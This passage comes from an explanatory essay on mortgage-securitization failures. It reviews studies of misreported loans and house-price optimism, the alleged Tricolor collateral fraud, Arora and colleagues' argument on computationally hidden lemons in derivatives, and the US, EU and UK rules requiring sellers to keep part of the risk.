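They concluded that the false statements probably entered late in the chain, after the lender had dealt with the borrower. A borrower might lie about where he intends to live, but he can hardly hide a second loan from a lender that made both loans on the same day. Every large, reputable firm that sold these securities had the same problem, so concern for reputation had not prevented it.

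Piskorski and colleagues found that pools with misrepresented loans did not sell at a discount, so investors received little or no compensation for the extra risk. Their earlier draft also found that lenders had charged somewhat higher interest rates on these loans, though not enough to cover the extra defaults. If investors had known what the lenders apparently suspected, they would have paid less.

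Griffin and Maturana (2016) used a broader definition of misreporting. They looked for unreported second loans and false claims about who would live in the house, and compared appraisals with a statistical estimate of each house's value. About 48 percent of the private securitized loans they studied, made from 2002 to 2007, had at least one sign of misreporting. Those loans were about 50 percent more likely to become delinquent than the others. Including appraisals probably explains much of the difference between 48 percent and the one in ten found with the narrower definition. A high appraisal is weaker evidence of misreporting than an unreported loan, because the statistical estimate may be wrong about a particular house.

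They also argued that the banks underwriting the bonds helped pass on false information they could have recognized. Both studies therefore place part of the problem between the lender and the investor, whereas the models of lost screening place it between the lender and the borrower. Paying a loan officer to ask better questions would not have stopped a firm further along the chain from omitting the answers, but a buyer who checked the files against credit bureau records might have caught the omission.

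### House prices and shared optimism

While house prices were rising, a borrower who had lied about his income could still avoid default by selling the house or refinancing. Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2009), in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, argued that the fall in prices mattered more than any change in lending standards. They agreed that loans from 2005 and 2006 were riskier than earlier ones, mainly because borrowers owed more relative to the value of their houses, and that investors could not easily see all of this debt. But the average loan made in 2006 was more likely to default within a year than the riskiest category of loans made in 2004, so the recorded change in risk would have been too small to explain the defaults even if lenders had made only loans in that category in 2006.

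The payment increases built into many subprime loans don't explain them either. Most defaults on adjustable-rate subprime loans came long before the first increase.

Gerardi and colleagues then fitted default models using only data from before 2005. Given the later path of house prices, the models predicted a large rise in foreclosures starting in 2007. Models based on individual loans predicted too small a rise. In loan-level data, a borrower who refinances twice and then loses the house counts as two successful loans and one failure. Records from Massachusetts gave a better estimate. They followed each owner from purchase to sale or foreclosure, and they went back to the late 1980s, so they included a period of falling prices.

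Analysts at the time also understood that falling house prices would cause large losses. In August 2005, a large investment bank estimated that a typical subprime deal would lose 17 percent if house prices fell by 5 percent over its life. Market prices implied a loss of 18.3 percent when Gerardi and colleagues wrote their paper. But the bank gave the fall in house prices a 5 percent chance, so it added less than one percentage point to the expected loss. The bank gave a 50 percent chance to prices rising by 5 percent and a 15 percent chance to a rise of 11 percent.

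Gerardi and colleagues took this as strong evidence against the idea that investors lost money because they couldn't evaluate loans made by others. The investors' models had worked reasonably well, but their forecast of house prices had not. However, Gerardi and colleagues acknowledged that their own models often predicted too few defaults. They thought lending standards might have declined in ways the data didn't record, or the models might have missed how sharply defaults rise when house prices fall. No research had yet distinguished between these explanations. Piskorski and colleagues' later evidence of hidden second loans makes the decline in standards more plausible, since hiding those loans would have made borrowers look safer in the investors' data.

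Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) tested whether mid-level managers in mortgage securitization had expected the housing crash. They compared the managers' home purchases and sales with those of lawyers and of financial analysts who covered other industries. Managers who expected a crash should have sold their houses or put off buying. On average, the managers did neither, and some groups bought more property during the boom.

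This is good evidence that many insiders expected house prices to rise, but it doesn't show that they thought the loan files were accurate. Someone who expects prices to rise has less reason to check a file, since they expect the sale of the house to cover the loan. Optimism may therefore have weakened screening as well as hidden the effects of weak screening, even at lenders such as Countrywide and Washington Mutual that kept many of their loans.

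### How many defaults poor screening could explain

The studies allow a rough calculation of the share of defaults that might not have happened if lenders had checked properly and reported honestly. If a share f of loans is misreported and those loans default e times more often than similar ones, where e is 0.7 for a 70 percent increase, the extra defaults make up

f × e / (1 + f × e)

of the total. With 14 percent of loans misreported and e at 0.7, that is 0.098 / 1.098, or about 9 percent.

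| Evidence | What it implies | Share of defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Piskorski and colleagues | 7 to 14% of loans default 70% more often | 5 to 9% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 4.5 points of the 46.8% delinquency rate at 620 | 10% |
| Rajan and colleagues | 6 points of the 33% default rate on 2006 loans | 18% |
| Griffin and Maturana | 48% of loans default about half again as often | 19% |

A reasonable guess is that poor screening and false reporting directly caused between one in twenty and one in five subprime defaults. None of the economists published this range, and the rows can't be added together because the same hidden second loan could be counted in every row. The estimates for misreporting may be too high, since some of those borrowers would have defaulted on an accurately reported loan anyway. They may also be too low, because each audit checked only two or three facts and none checked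 the borrower's job. The figure for loans at a credit score of 620 applies only to borrowers near that score, and is valid only if easier sales caused the jump.

Any such share also depends on house prices, because careless lending and falling prices make each other worse. Suppose default rates would have been as follows.

| | House prices keep rising | House prices fall |
|---|---|---|
| Careful checking | 5% | 25% |
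| Careless checking | 6% | 30% |

The default rate rises from 5 to 30 percent when checking gets worse and prices fall. Careless checking adds 5 points if prices fall, but only 1 point if they keep rising, which would have made it hard to notice during the boom. With careful checking, the default rate in the crash would still have been 25 percent, so better checking would have prevented about 17 percent of the defaults.

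The calculation treats house prices as given, so the range above excludes any effect that lending had through prices. If easy credit had pushed prices up, lending would also be responsible for part of their fall. Gerardi and colleagues took no position on whether this happened. Mian and Sufi's results suggest that it did to some extent, but they concern how much credit lenders supplied, not how carefully they checked borrowers.

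### Tricolor

Lenders can still lose money by relying on records that the borrower controls. Tricolor Holdings, which sold used cars and lent its customers the money to buy them, filed for bankruptcy on September 10, 2025. It had about 65 dealerships, mostly in Texas and California, and over 60,000 outstanding loans, many to immigrants without credit histories. It funded these loans with warehouse credit lines from banks, then bundled the loans and sold bonds backed by them to investors, according to the Reynolds Center's *No credit, no problem* (2026).

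In *CEO, CFO, COO Charged In Connection With Billion-Dollar Collapse Of Tricolor Auto* (2025), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleged that Tricolor executives had been deceiving lenders since about 2018. It said that by August 2025 Tricolor had pledged about $2.2 billion of collateral but had only about $1.4 billion, partly because it had pledged the same loans to more than one lender. Suppose Tricolor pledged a $10,000 car loan to two banks and each lent $8,000 against it. The banks would be owed $16,000, but the customer would repay at most $10,000 of principal. Each bank's $2,000 haircut would protect it if the loan lost some of its value, but not if another bank had a claim on the same loan.

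The indictment also alleges that employees edited records, and *Money For Nothing* (2026), an account of the case by the law firm Cadwalader, describes these allegations in detail. Employees allegedly changed the dates of customers' last payments so that overdue loans looked current, and sometimes claimed that loans Tricolor had already written off were good collateral. When lenders audited the collateral, employees allegedly entered fake payments and altered the records of which lender held which loan.

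Lenders began asking questions in the summer of 2025, partly because the balances on loans that Tricolor reported as current were not falling. Prosecutors say that Daniel Chu, the founder and chief executive, said in a secretly recorded call that there would be a problem if an auditor told them to "pull this up on your screen". If the recording is accurate, he expected the scheme to survive checks of the documents that Tricolor sent out but not a direct look at its system.

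On August 18, 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Chu and two other former executives on behalf of a different group of victims, the bond investors. According to the SEC's *Daniel Chu; Jerome Kollar; Ameryn Seibold* (2026), Tricolor raised over $1.9 billion from these investors and told them nobody else had a claim on the loans behind the bonds. It still owed them more than $945 million when it went bankrupt. JPMorgan Chase, Barclays and Fifth Third, which had lent to Tricolor, each reported losses of at least $100 million. Investors also sued the three banks, claiming they had missed obvious warning signs while marketing Tricolor's debt, but a judge dismissed that suit in June 2026, according to Finance News Network's *Former Tricolor COO Pleads Guilty Amidst Collapse*.

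If the allegations are true, the Tricolor case resembles the false loan files more than it resembles lost screening. Tricolor's lenders could have compared their collateral lists with each other, much as Piskorski and colleagues compared loan files with credit records.

Three former executives have pleaded guilty and are cooperating with prosecutors, so there is little doubt that some of the fraud took place. Chu has pleaded not guilty, and his part in it remains unproven. His trial is due to start on January 25, 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Federal Judge Grants Evidentiary Hearing on Motion to Suppress* (2026). Cameron (2026) reported in *Ex-Tricolor CEO Gets Partial Win Over Device Searches* that in November 2026 the judge excluded some of the evidence agents had taken from Chu's devices and accounts but let prosecutors use the rest.

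## A mathematical argument that hidden bad assets cannot be found in time

Piskorski and colleagues could find the hidden second loans because credit bureaus kept separate records to compare with the loan files. Arora, Barak and colleagues (2009) described a way for a seller to cheat even when every record is accurate and public. In *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, they argued that buyers would have enough information to uncover the trick, but that the search would take too long even for a large bank.

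### What lemons cost a buyer

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the market for used cars to explain how hidden defects can stop trade. Suppose a working car is worth $1,000, a fifth of all cars are worthless "lemons", and only the seller knows which they are. Buyers will pay at most $800, so the owner of a good car will sell only if it is worth at least $200 less to him than to a buyer. Arora and colleagues call this gap the lemon cost and measure it for derivatives, contracts such as CDO slices whose payoff depends on other assets.

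Suppose a seller has 16 classes of loan, with two loans in each class. A class might be loans made in one state to people with similar credit scores. Each loan pays $100 half of the time and nothing the other half, independently of the rest. The seller builds eight derivatives, each from four loans of different classes. A derivative pays its buyer $100 unless all four of its loans default. The seller keeps anything else the loans pay, so the seller holds the first-loss piece. Each derivative fails one time in 16, and the eight together are worth $750.

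Now suppose that four of the classes are lemons, whose loans always default, and that only the seller knows which four. Each lemon in a derivative doubles the derivative's chance of failing, from 1 in 16 with no lemons to 1 in 8 with one, up to certain failure with four.

| Where the eight lemon loans are | What buyers can expect | Loss caused by lemons |
|---|---|---|
| There are none | $750 | $0 |
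| One in each derivative | $700 | $50 |
| Four in each of two derivatives | $562.50 | $187.50 |

The loans will pay $1,200 on average wherever the seller puts the lemons, so the seller gains whatever buyers lose from the placement. The first-loss piece that the seller keeps is worth $500 if the seller spreads the lemons evenly and $637.50 if it packs them into two derivatives, so the seller profits from cheating. Many people in finance expected that keeping the first-loss piece would prevent this.

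The formal definition assumes the worst placement:

lemon cost = expected payoff with no lemons − lowest expected payoff with n lemons, over all ways of placing them

In this example it is $187.50. But a buyer could easily spot the trick, because there are only 28 pairs of derivatives to compare and the two bad ones contain the same four classes, which would happen by chance in only about one portfolio in a thousand.

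### A few hundred lemons among 10,000 loans

The trick is harder to detect in large derivatives, because a small share of lemons is enough to ruin them. If 10,000 independent loans each default half of the time, the number of defaults is usually within about 50 of 5,000 and almost never exceeds 5,150. A derivative that pays in full up to 5,150 defaults looks very safe. If the seller replaces 600 of the loans with lemons, the expected number of defaults rises to 5,300, and the derivative is almost certain to fail. Arora and colleagues compare this to an election in which a bloc about the size of the square root of the electorate can swing the result if everyone else votes at random.

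| Loans in the derivative | It fails above | Lemons that make failure almost certain | Share of the loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65 defaults | 60 | 60% |
| 10,000 | 5,150 defaults | 600 | 6% |
| 1,000,000 | 501,500 defaults | 6,000 | 0.6% |

The seller has a limited supply of lemons, and spreading the lemons evenly would do little harm because every derivative has a safety margin. The seller does better to put slightly fewer than the expected number in most derivatives and pack the rest into a small group, which Arora and colleagues call a booby trap. The seller fills the remaining places in the trapped derivatives at random and uses every class about equally often across the portfolio. A buyer who examines one trapped derivative sees 10,000 loans from 10,000 different classes and cannot tell that 600 of those classes are lemons.

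The trap shows up only in the pattern of the whole portfolio. This pattern can be drawn as a bipartite graph, with a row of dots for the derivatives above a row of dots for the asset classes, and a line from each derivative to every class it contains. The lines run at random in an honest portfolio, but a trapped one contains a dense subgraph, which is a group of derivatives and a group of classes with many more lines between them than chance would produce. In the small example, the dense subgraph consists of two derivatives and four classes, with all eight possible lines between them.

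### Why the search takes too long

A buyer with unlimited computing power could check every group of classes of the right size to see whether it appears too often in any group of derivatives. Random portfolios almost never contain a dense subgraph, so a buyer who found no dense subgraph would know that the portfolio was safe without learning which classes were lemons. But with 1,000 classes there are about 3.4 × 10^41 groups of 20. A computer that checked a billion billion groups a second would need about ten million billion years.

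A cleverer method might avoid checking every group, as comparing pairs did in the small example. Arora and colleagues assume that no fast method exists for large portfolios. An algorithm counts as fast here if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Let N be the number of classes, M the number of derivatives, D the number of assets in each, and n the number of lemon classes. The trap consists of m derivatives with d lemons in each. The densest subgraph assumption is that no fast algorithm can tell a trapped portfolio from a random one noticeably better than by guessing, provided that

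(m × d² / n)² is much smaller than M × D² / N

and that the numbers of lemon classes and trapped derivatives are not too small. When d is about √D, this means that the seller can hide a trap of up to roughly n × √(M/N) derivatives. Larger or denser traps would show up in known tests, such as counting the classes that each pair of derivatives shares.

Nobody has proved the assumption, and it is more specialized than the well-known conjecture that P ≠ NP. That conjecture concerns worst cases, since it implies that every fast algorithm will fail on some inputs to certain problems. Similarly, Braverman and Pasricha's *The computational hardness of pricing compound options* shows that some options on options are very hard to price, but leaves open whether a typical one is. A cheating seller, however, needs the portfolio it makes today to be hard to check and to look like an ordinary random one.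 The assumption therefore has to hold for average cases, as in cryptography, where almost every key must be hard to break. Three cryptographers, including Barak, had already proposed a similar problem as a basis for secret codes.

The best algorithm known at the time, from Bhaskara and colleagues' *Detecting High Log-Densities* (2010), gets within a factor of about the fourth root of the number of dots, which is still far off for a large graph. Two later papers, *Polynomial integrality gaps for strong SDP relaxations of Densest k-subgraph* (2011) and *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Densest k-Subgraph* (2023), found limits on powerful families of algorithms for a closely related problem. These results make the assumption more believable, but they don't rule out other kinds of algorithms. Arora and colleagues stated the assumption in almost the strongest form that the known algorithms allowed,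 and acknowledged that better algorithms would reduce their estimates of the lemon cost.

### What the assumption implies

If the assumption is true, the lemon cost depends on whether buyers can find a trap. The costs come from the 2012 revision of the paper and leave out constants and smaller terms. A threshold product pays a fixed sum or nothing, while a tranched product loses only the amount by which defaults exceed the threshold.

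| What the seller offers | Buyer with unlimited computing power | Buyer with realistic computing power |
|---|---|---|
| The assets themselves | n | n |
| Threshold products | n × N/(M√D) | n × √(N/M) |
| Tranched products | n × N/(MD) | n × √(N/(MD)) |
| A CDO made of threshold products | close to 0 | N/4 |
| A CDO made of tranched products | close to 0 | n × √(N/(MD)) |

The second row comes from counting derivatives. Each one pays about N/M, and the largest trap the seller can hide contains about n × √(M/N) of them, so the total is n × √(N/M). A buyer who can check for traps still faces the small clusters that occur by chance in a random portfolio, but these contain only about n/√D derivatives.

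Suppose there are a million asset classes, 10,000 of them lemons, and 250,000 derivatives with 10,000 assets each. Without derivatives, the lemon cost is 10,000. Threshold products, which are supposed to protect buyers from lemons, reduce it to 400 for a buyer who can find traps but raise it to 20,000 for one who can't.

The effect is greatest when the seller builds a CDO out of threshold products. The seller can set the outer threshold halfway between the number of failures buyers expect and the number the trap will cause. Buyers then see a CDO that is almost certain to pay, although it is almost certain to fail. The last column is N/4 because that is the CDO's entire payoff.

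Honest sellers lose too, because buyers who can't rule out hidden bad assets will assume they are there. Arora and colleagues gave an example in which sellers value a dollar of future income at 90 cents. A seller whose assets are worth 90 loses 9 if it sells nothing, 6.2 if it sells them directly, and 1 if it can put them all in one tranched CDO. If it has to make many CDOs, it loses 2.3 when buyers can check them and 8.5 when they can't. The 2.3 and 8.5 depend on values chosen for illustration, but they show how bad assets that buyers can't find could make a market nearly useless.

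### Payoffs, repeated classes and size

The threat is much smaller for tranched products, which were the usual kind. Each additional default costs their buyers at most the value of one asset, so a trap can't raise the lemon cost above n. In the example with a million classes, the lemon cost would be 4 for a buyer who can find traps and 200 for one who can't, out of a possible 10,000. Arora and colleagues thought threshold products were still relevant because a small loss on a bond could lead to a downgrade and a collapse in its price, much as if the bond had stopped paying altogether.

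For both threshold and tranched products, the cost to a buyer who can't find traps is √(MD/N) times the cost to one who can. MD/N is the number of assets in each class, which is also how often the class appears across the portfolio. If each class appears only once, the gap disappears. Zuckerman (2010), in *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives*, noted that a single mortgage does not usually back several derivatives, although a single company's debt often does. Arora and colleagues avoided this difficulty by grouping similar mortgages into classes. Their argument then requires the seller to know that a whole class is bad and buyers not to know it. This is less plausible than a seller having private knowledge of individual loans, since anyone with data on past defaults can study a class.

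The trick also needs very large numbers. Mother Jones quoted an example with 1,000 CDOs and 1,000 asset classes. A buyer with unlimited computing power could find the tampering, so the magazine went too far in reporting that a buyer could never prove it, "not even in theory".

At this size, an ordinary computer could probably find the trapped CDOs as well. Suppose each CDO contains 100 assets and fails if more than 65 of them default, and 50 of the classes are lemons. If the seller assigns assets at random, about 4 of the 1,000 CDOs will fail. If the seller puts 40 lemons into each of 50 CDOs, about 46 will fail. But any two of those 50 CDOs share about 36 classes, while two randomly filled CDOs share about 10. A computer can compare all 499,500 pairs in very little time. With only 20 lemons in each, the trapped CDOs would be harder to spot, but they would fail only about 11 percent of the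 time.

Restoring the constants shrinks the trap in the larger example too. The paper's choice of 6√D lemons per trapped derivative makes d² equal to 36D, so the largest trap that meets the condition is 36 times smaller. The cost to a buyer with realistic computing power falls from 20,000 to about 560, far below the 10,000 that lemons would cost without derivatives. Neither figure is a forecast, because the assumption concerns what happens as the numbers grow without limit. But the claim that derivatives make the lemon problem worse is much less certain for portfolios of a realistic size than for enormous ones.

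The model also assumes that buyers can see the seller's whole portfolio, know how many lemons to expect, and know the correct probability of default. Real buyers had none of these advantages, so the result would be stronger evidence about a transparent market than about the 2006 market.

### Taking the assignment away from the seller

If a trusted outsider assigned the assets to derivatives at random, the trap would be removed, and even a buyer with little computing power would face only the lower cost in the table. Arora and colleagues mention this idea in a footnote, but note that it is difficult because real sellers have to meet other requirements when they build a portfolio, such as spreading loans across regions.

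The seller would also have to commit to a numbered list of assets before the outsider drew the random numbers. Zuckerman considered a rule that would generate the assignment from the current time using a scrambling function. A seller could still try many different times, or renumber its assets, until it got an arrangement it liked. In the portfolio of eight derivatives, about one random assignment in a thousand gives two derivatives the same four classes. A seller that could redraw several thousand times would probably get such an assignment, and it could then number its lemons to match.

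Another approach is to fine the seller if a trap is discovered after the loans have defaulted. This would work in the simplest model, where every loan in a lemon class defaults. But if default rates range from 20 to 80 percent in good classes and from 50 to 80 percent in lemon classes, half of the good classes look just like lemons, and the trap may stay hidden. Fines could also be unfair to sellers, because a buyer who found a dense subgraph that arose by accident could demand the fine for an honest deal.

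The 2009 version of the paper proposed changing the payoff instead, for example by paying only if an odd number of assets survive. As long as one asset is still a fair coin toss, so is the whole derivative, and the seller gains almost nothing until it controls nearly every asset. However, an extra default can then trigger a payout, which no ordinary investor would want. A seller that could influence the last asset to be decided would also control the result.

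The other design takes the majority result in each group of three assets, then groups those results in threes and does the same, and so on until one result remains. With 59,049 assets, 243 lemons raise the chance of failure from 50 percent to at most 62 percent. The same lemons would raise it to about 84 percent if the derivative simply paid when most of its assets survived. Buyers could also find a harmful trap afterwards. But the product fails half of the time even without lemons, so it cannot replace a safe senior tranche. The 2012 version of the paper leaves out the details of both designs.

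Zuckerman kept the usual tranches but restricted which assets could go together. A regulator, or a seller trying to attract buyers, would fix the diagram in advance, and the seller could decide only which asset went in which position. The diagram would be an expander graph, in which any small group of assets connects to nearly as many different derivatives as possible, so the seller has no dense subgraph to exploit. Proving that an arbitrary diagram has this property is difficult, but mathematicians know how to construct diagrams that do.

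A simple rule of this kind would forbid any two of the eight derivatives from sharing more than one class. The seller could still put all four lemon classes into one derivative, but the other loans from those classes would then have to go into four different derivatives. Buyers could expect $631.25, compared with $562.50 when the seller could place loans freely and $700 when it spread the lemons evenly, so the rule would prevent half of the loss from dishonest placement. In Zuckerman's general result, if each asset is in d derivatives and, for each lemon, at least d − Δ of those derivatives contain no other lemon, the most value the seller can shift by moving lemons around is proportional to Δ instead of d.

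Zuckerman's proof covers tranched products and allows all the assets to depend on common factors such as house prices, which makes it more realistic than the original model. It requires that each asset appear in relatively few derivatives and that all good assets have the same distribution of payoffs, and it does not cover CDOs made of other CDOs. It protects buyers only from the way the seller arranges the lemons. Buyers still bear the cost of the lemons, and the seller can still put more of them into the deal.

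### Whether sellers did this before 2008

There is no evidence that any seller planted a dense subgraph before the crisis. Arora and colleagues did not look for one in real portfolios, and warned that a test would be difficult because there was no public record of each firm's trades and a planted subgraph might be undetectable even afterwards. Real sellers also tried to combine assets that seemed unrelated instead of choosing them at random, so there is no random pattern to compare their portfolios with.

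Zuckerman wrote that sellers appeared to have packed lemons into their CDOs without buyers' knowledge, but his only source was Michael Lewis's book *The Big Short*. In a 2011 summary for a computing magazine, Arora and colleagues pointed to Goldman Sachs's Abacus deal. The SEC alleged that Goldman had let Paulson, an investor betting against the mortgages, help select them. Two banks that bought slices of the deal lost almost $1 billion within months.

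If the allegation was true, the seller's side deliberately put bad assets into a CDO and hid who had chosen them, which no amount of computing would have revealed. Gemstone 7 got its AAA ratings even though some of its lenders were known in the industry for poor loans. The rating agencies evaluated derivatives with simple simulations that would have missed even an easily detectable trap, so sellers did not need one that was mathematically hard to find.

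## Rules that made sellers keep part of the risk

In 2010 Congress ordered the firms that assemble securitizations to keep at least 5 percent of the credit risk of what they sell. The requirement is in Section 941 of the Dodd-Frank Act, Congress's main response to the financial crisis. Six federal agencies agreed on the detailed rule in October 2014. It took effect for home loans in December 2015 and for other assets a year later.

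The duty to keep part of the risk falls on the sponsor, and lenders that sell to a sponsor are not subject to it, as Furfine (2018) points out in *The Impact of Risk Retention Regulation on the Underwriting of Securitized Mortgages*. Under this rule, Goldman's subsidiary would have had to keep a share of the New Century pool, but New Century could still have sold every loan. The hope is that a sponsor with money at risk will choose lenders more carefully. In a 2009 paper, Keys and colleagues found that independent mortgage companies made better loans than regulated banks. They took this as support for retention rules, but they had in mind a rule for every lender.

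### How a sponsor can keep 5 percent

A sponsor with a vertical share keeps at least 5 percent of every class of bonds, from the safest to the riskiest. A sponsor with a horizontal share keeps the first-loss piece, which must be worth at least 5 percent of the fair value of the whole deal. A sponsor can also combine the two in an "L-shaped" share, for example 3 percent vertical and 2 percent horizontal.

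In the earlier example of a trust with 100 loans of $200,000, a vertical share of the $20 million pool has a face value of $1 million. The first-loss piece has to have a larger face value, because investors pay much less than face value for bonds that absorb losses first. If they would pay half, the sponsor has to keep a piece with a face value of about $1.9 million.

| Defaults out of 100 | Total loss | Loss on a vertical share | Loss on a first-loss piece |
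|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $320,000 | $16,000 | $320,000 |
| 20 | $1.6 million | $80,000 | $1.6 million |
| 60 | $4.8 million | $240,000 | $1.9 million |

The two shares have about the same market value, but preventing one default saves the sponsor $4,000 with a vertical share and $80,000 with the first-loss piece. The twenty-fourth default wipes out the first-loss piece, and after that only a vertical share gives the sponsor a reason to prevent defaults, though that reason can be weak. Under Ashcraft and Schuermann's loss projections, a vertical share of the New Century pool would have cost Goldman between $3.8 million and $7.5 million, less than 1 percent of the deal's value.

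The sponsor may not sell its share or hedge the credit risk. Sponsors could do both in 2006. For home loans, the ban ends between five and seven years after the sale, depending on how quickly borrowers repay. For most other assets, it can end after two years. Five years is long enough to cover the defaults that might follow the payment increases on a 2/28 loan.

For commercial mortgages, which are loans on buildings such as offices, shops and apartment blocks, the sponsor can also sell the first-loss piece to one or two outside investors, called B-piece buyers, who hold the risk in its place. These buyers must examine every loan in the pool, have enough money to absorb the losses, and hold the piece for at least five years. The sponsor remains responsible for their compliance. Regulators chose five years because they expected the quality of the lending to be clear by then, so that a careless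 buyer would get a low price when selling its piece.

B-piece buyers existed before the crisis, and a sponsor that couldn't find one usually had to abandon the deal. These buyers were property specialists who reviewed detailed information on the ten largest loans, typically half of the pool by value, and could ask the sponsor to remove loans they disliked. In the years just before the crisis they rarely asked for removals, and they were free to resell their pieces immediately.

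### Who does not have to keep a share

The largest exemption covers bonds that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guarantee. The two companies already bear the credit risk through their guarantee, so regulators saw no need for them to keep a separate 5 percent. The exemption lasts only while the companies remain under federal control with the government's financial support.

Pools made up entirely of "qualified residential mortgages" are also exempt. Regulators defined these the same way the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau defines a qualified mortgage. The lender has to verify the borrower's income, and the loan can't let the balance grow, so neither the low-documentation loans nor the option adjustable-rate loans of 2006 would pass. But the definition has no minimum credit score or down payment. Regulators proposed requiring a 20 percent down payment in 2011 but later dropped the requirement.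 Floros and White (2016) questioned leaving out the credit score and the loan-to-value ratio, since both help predict default.

Regulators were stricter with commercial mortgages. To qualify for the exemption, a loan on an office building needs rental income of at least one and a half times its payments, a term of at least ten years and a low loan-to-value ratio, and it can't be interest-only. Furfine estimated that only about 4 percent of the commercial loans in his sample, excluding those in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac deals, would meet the standard.

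In 2018 a court created another exemption, for managers of the most common type of collateralized loan obligation, or CLO. A CLO buys loans to companies and sells tranches backed by them. In this type, the manager chooses loans on the open market and the CLO itself buys them, so the manager never owns them. The agencies had treated the manager as the sponsor and required it to keep 5 percent of the risk. The managers' trade association sued, and the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled in its favour. The court held that the law applies only to a firm that transfers assets to someone else, and that a manager that has never owned the loans can't transfer them or "retain" any of their risk.

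The ruling follows the wording of the law closely, but its effect on incentives is odd. The manager chooses the loans in the pool, which is why the agencies wanted it to have money at stake. A bank that moves its own loans into a CLO must still keep a share of the risk.

### The European rule and the reforms of 2026

The European Union also requires 5 percent, under Article 6 of its 2017 Securitisation Regulation, and the United Kingdom kept the requirement after leaving the EU. European sellers can keep a slice of every class, a first-loss piece, or a random selection of the loans they would otherwise have sold. The random selection leaves them with the same mixture of good and bad loans as the investors. Europe measures a first-loss piece by the face value of the loans, so in the trust of 100 loans it would be $1 million instead of about $1.9 million. The seller has to keep its share for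 the life of the deal, and there is no exemption for safe home loans.

European rules also require investors such as banks and pension funds to check that someone has kept the required share of the risk before they buy the bonds. US rules place the duty on the sponsor instead.

In Europe, the sponsor, the original lender or another "originator" can hold the share. An originator can be a company that bought the loans on its own account before securitizing them, so a fund manager might set up a company just to hold the required piece. The regulation therefore excludes companies that exist only to securitize loans. The European Parliament's *Amending Regulation (EU) 2017/2402 on securitisation* describes this "sole purpose test" as an important safeguard against loopholes, but says it needs adjusting so it doesn't exclude suitable businesses.

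The Parliament's economic committee wanted the European Banking Authority to write more detailed criteria and wanted automatic approval for companies that securitize loans to finance a business selling goods or non-financial services. The law firm Orrick's *European Parliament Finalises Securitisation Regulation and Capital Requirements Regulation Reform Proposals* (2026) criticized the automatic approval as too narrow because it leaves out credit funds that use securitization to finance the loans they make.

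Negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's member governments agreed on wider reforms on October 21, 2026, according to the law firm Walkers' *EU Council And Parliament Strike Deal To Revitalise The EU Securitisation Market* (2026). Banks that invest in low-risk securitizations would need less capital, some investment funds could buy more of them, and reporting would become simpler. Neither that article nor EUbusiness' *EU Council and Parliament strike deal to revitalise EU securitisation market* (2026) lists any change to the 5 percent share. Parliament and the member governments still have to approve the final text.

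British regulators went further in their 2026 proposals. According to Mondaq's *The United Kingdom Consults On Significant Changes To Its Securitisation Framework*, investors would no longer have to check that a British seller had kept its share. They would have to verify that a foreign seller's interests were aligned with theirs, which the seller could show by keeping 5 percent or in other ways, such as a management fee that depends on the loans' performance. A performance fee can reward careful selection without tying up capital, but a manager that earns nothing from a bad deal still loses less than one that owns 5 percent of it.

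### Shares that firms kept by choice before 2008

Sponsors and investors often kept pieces of deals before any law required it, which gave economists some evidence on whether retention helped. Begley and Purnanandam (2017) studied private pools of home loans made before the crisis and used the size of the first-loss piece when the bonds were issued to measure how much risk the sponsor kept. Loans performed better in deals with larger first-loss pieces. The measure is indirect because a sponsor could sell or hedge the piece afterwards.

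Demiroglu and James (2012) compared deals in which the lender and the sponsor belonged to the same company with deals in which they did not. Loans from affiliated lenders were better, both in their recorded characteristics and in ways the records did not show. A lender that sells to its own parent has some reason to care about the parent's losses, and the parent may also see more easily how the lender works.

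Neither result shows that a compulsory share would have the same effect. In the signaling models, lenders keep a large share because their loans are good. A comparison of firms that chose their own shares can't distinguish those lenders from ones that became careful because they kept a share.

Ashcraft, Gooriah and Kermani (2019) came closer by studying commercial mortgages during the growth of CDOs, which gave B-piece buyers a new way to sell their pieces. They found that where these buyers kept less of the risk, the safer bonds in the same deals were more likely to default. Any one buyer had little control over the growth of the CDO market, so this is better evidence that reduced exposure itself did harm.

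Retention also exposes the seller to risk. Cheng cites a 2013 study by Sarkisyan and Casu, who found that retained interests had made banks more likely to fail before the crisis. The economist Paul Willen argued in 2014 that financial firms' large holdings of real-estate risk had made the crisis worse, so a rule that increased those holdings would be a mistake. Countrywide and Washington Mutual, which held option adjustable-rate loans, are examples of such firms. Keeping a 5 percent share of the pools it sells would add much less to a bank's risk than those whole loans did.

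### Commercial mortgages after the rule

Furfine used loans securitized by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which were exempt from the rule, as a comparison group. Both companies securitize commercial mortgages, mostly on apartment buildings, and these loans made up about 60 percent of the market by value. Furfine collected 62,155 loans from deals completed between January 2014 and March 2018, of which 49,319 were in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac deals and 12,836 were in private deals. The rule applied only to the 3,036 private loans in deals completed after December 24, 2016.

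He used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. If interest rates rose by 0.3 points for everyone, the comparison would remove that rise and leave only the change specific to the private loans. The averages in his data were as follows.

| | Private loans, before | Private loans, after | Exempt loans, before | Exempt loans, after | Difference between the changes |
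|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rate | 4.66% | 4.75% | 3.96% | 3.90% | +0.15 points |
| Loan as a share of property value | 65.2% | 61.2% | 68.5% | 68.7% | −4.2 points |
| Property income divided by loan payments | 1.81 | 2.01 | 1.65 | 1.55 | +0.29 |

Private loans became safer and slightly more expensive. Furfine then controlled for market interest rates, loan size, lender, property type and location, and allowed for lenders in late 2016 being unsure whether a loan would be sold before the deadline. With these adjustments, the rule was associated with interest rates 0.47 percentage points higher, loan-to-value ratios 3.6 percentage points lower and ratios of income to loan payments 0.26 higher. On a $10 million building, the owner could borrow about $360,000 less and would pay roughly $29,000 a year more in interest on the remaining loan.

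The estimated effect on interest rates is less certain than the effect on loan size, because it tripled as Furfine added controls. About 40 percent of the simple 0.15-point difference came from a fall in rates on the exempt loans, and that part is an effect of the rule only if private rates would have fallen by as much without it. Apartments backed 87 percent of the exempt loans and about 21 percent of the private ones. Furfine got similar results using only apartment loans, so this difference doesn't seem to explain the main findings.

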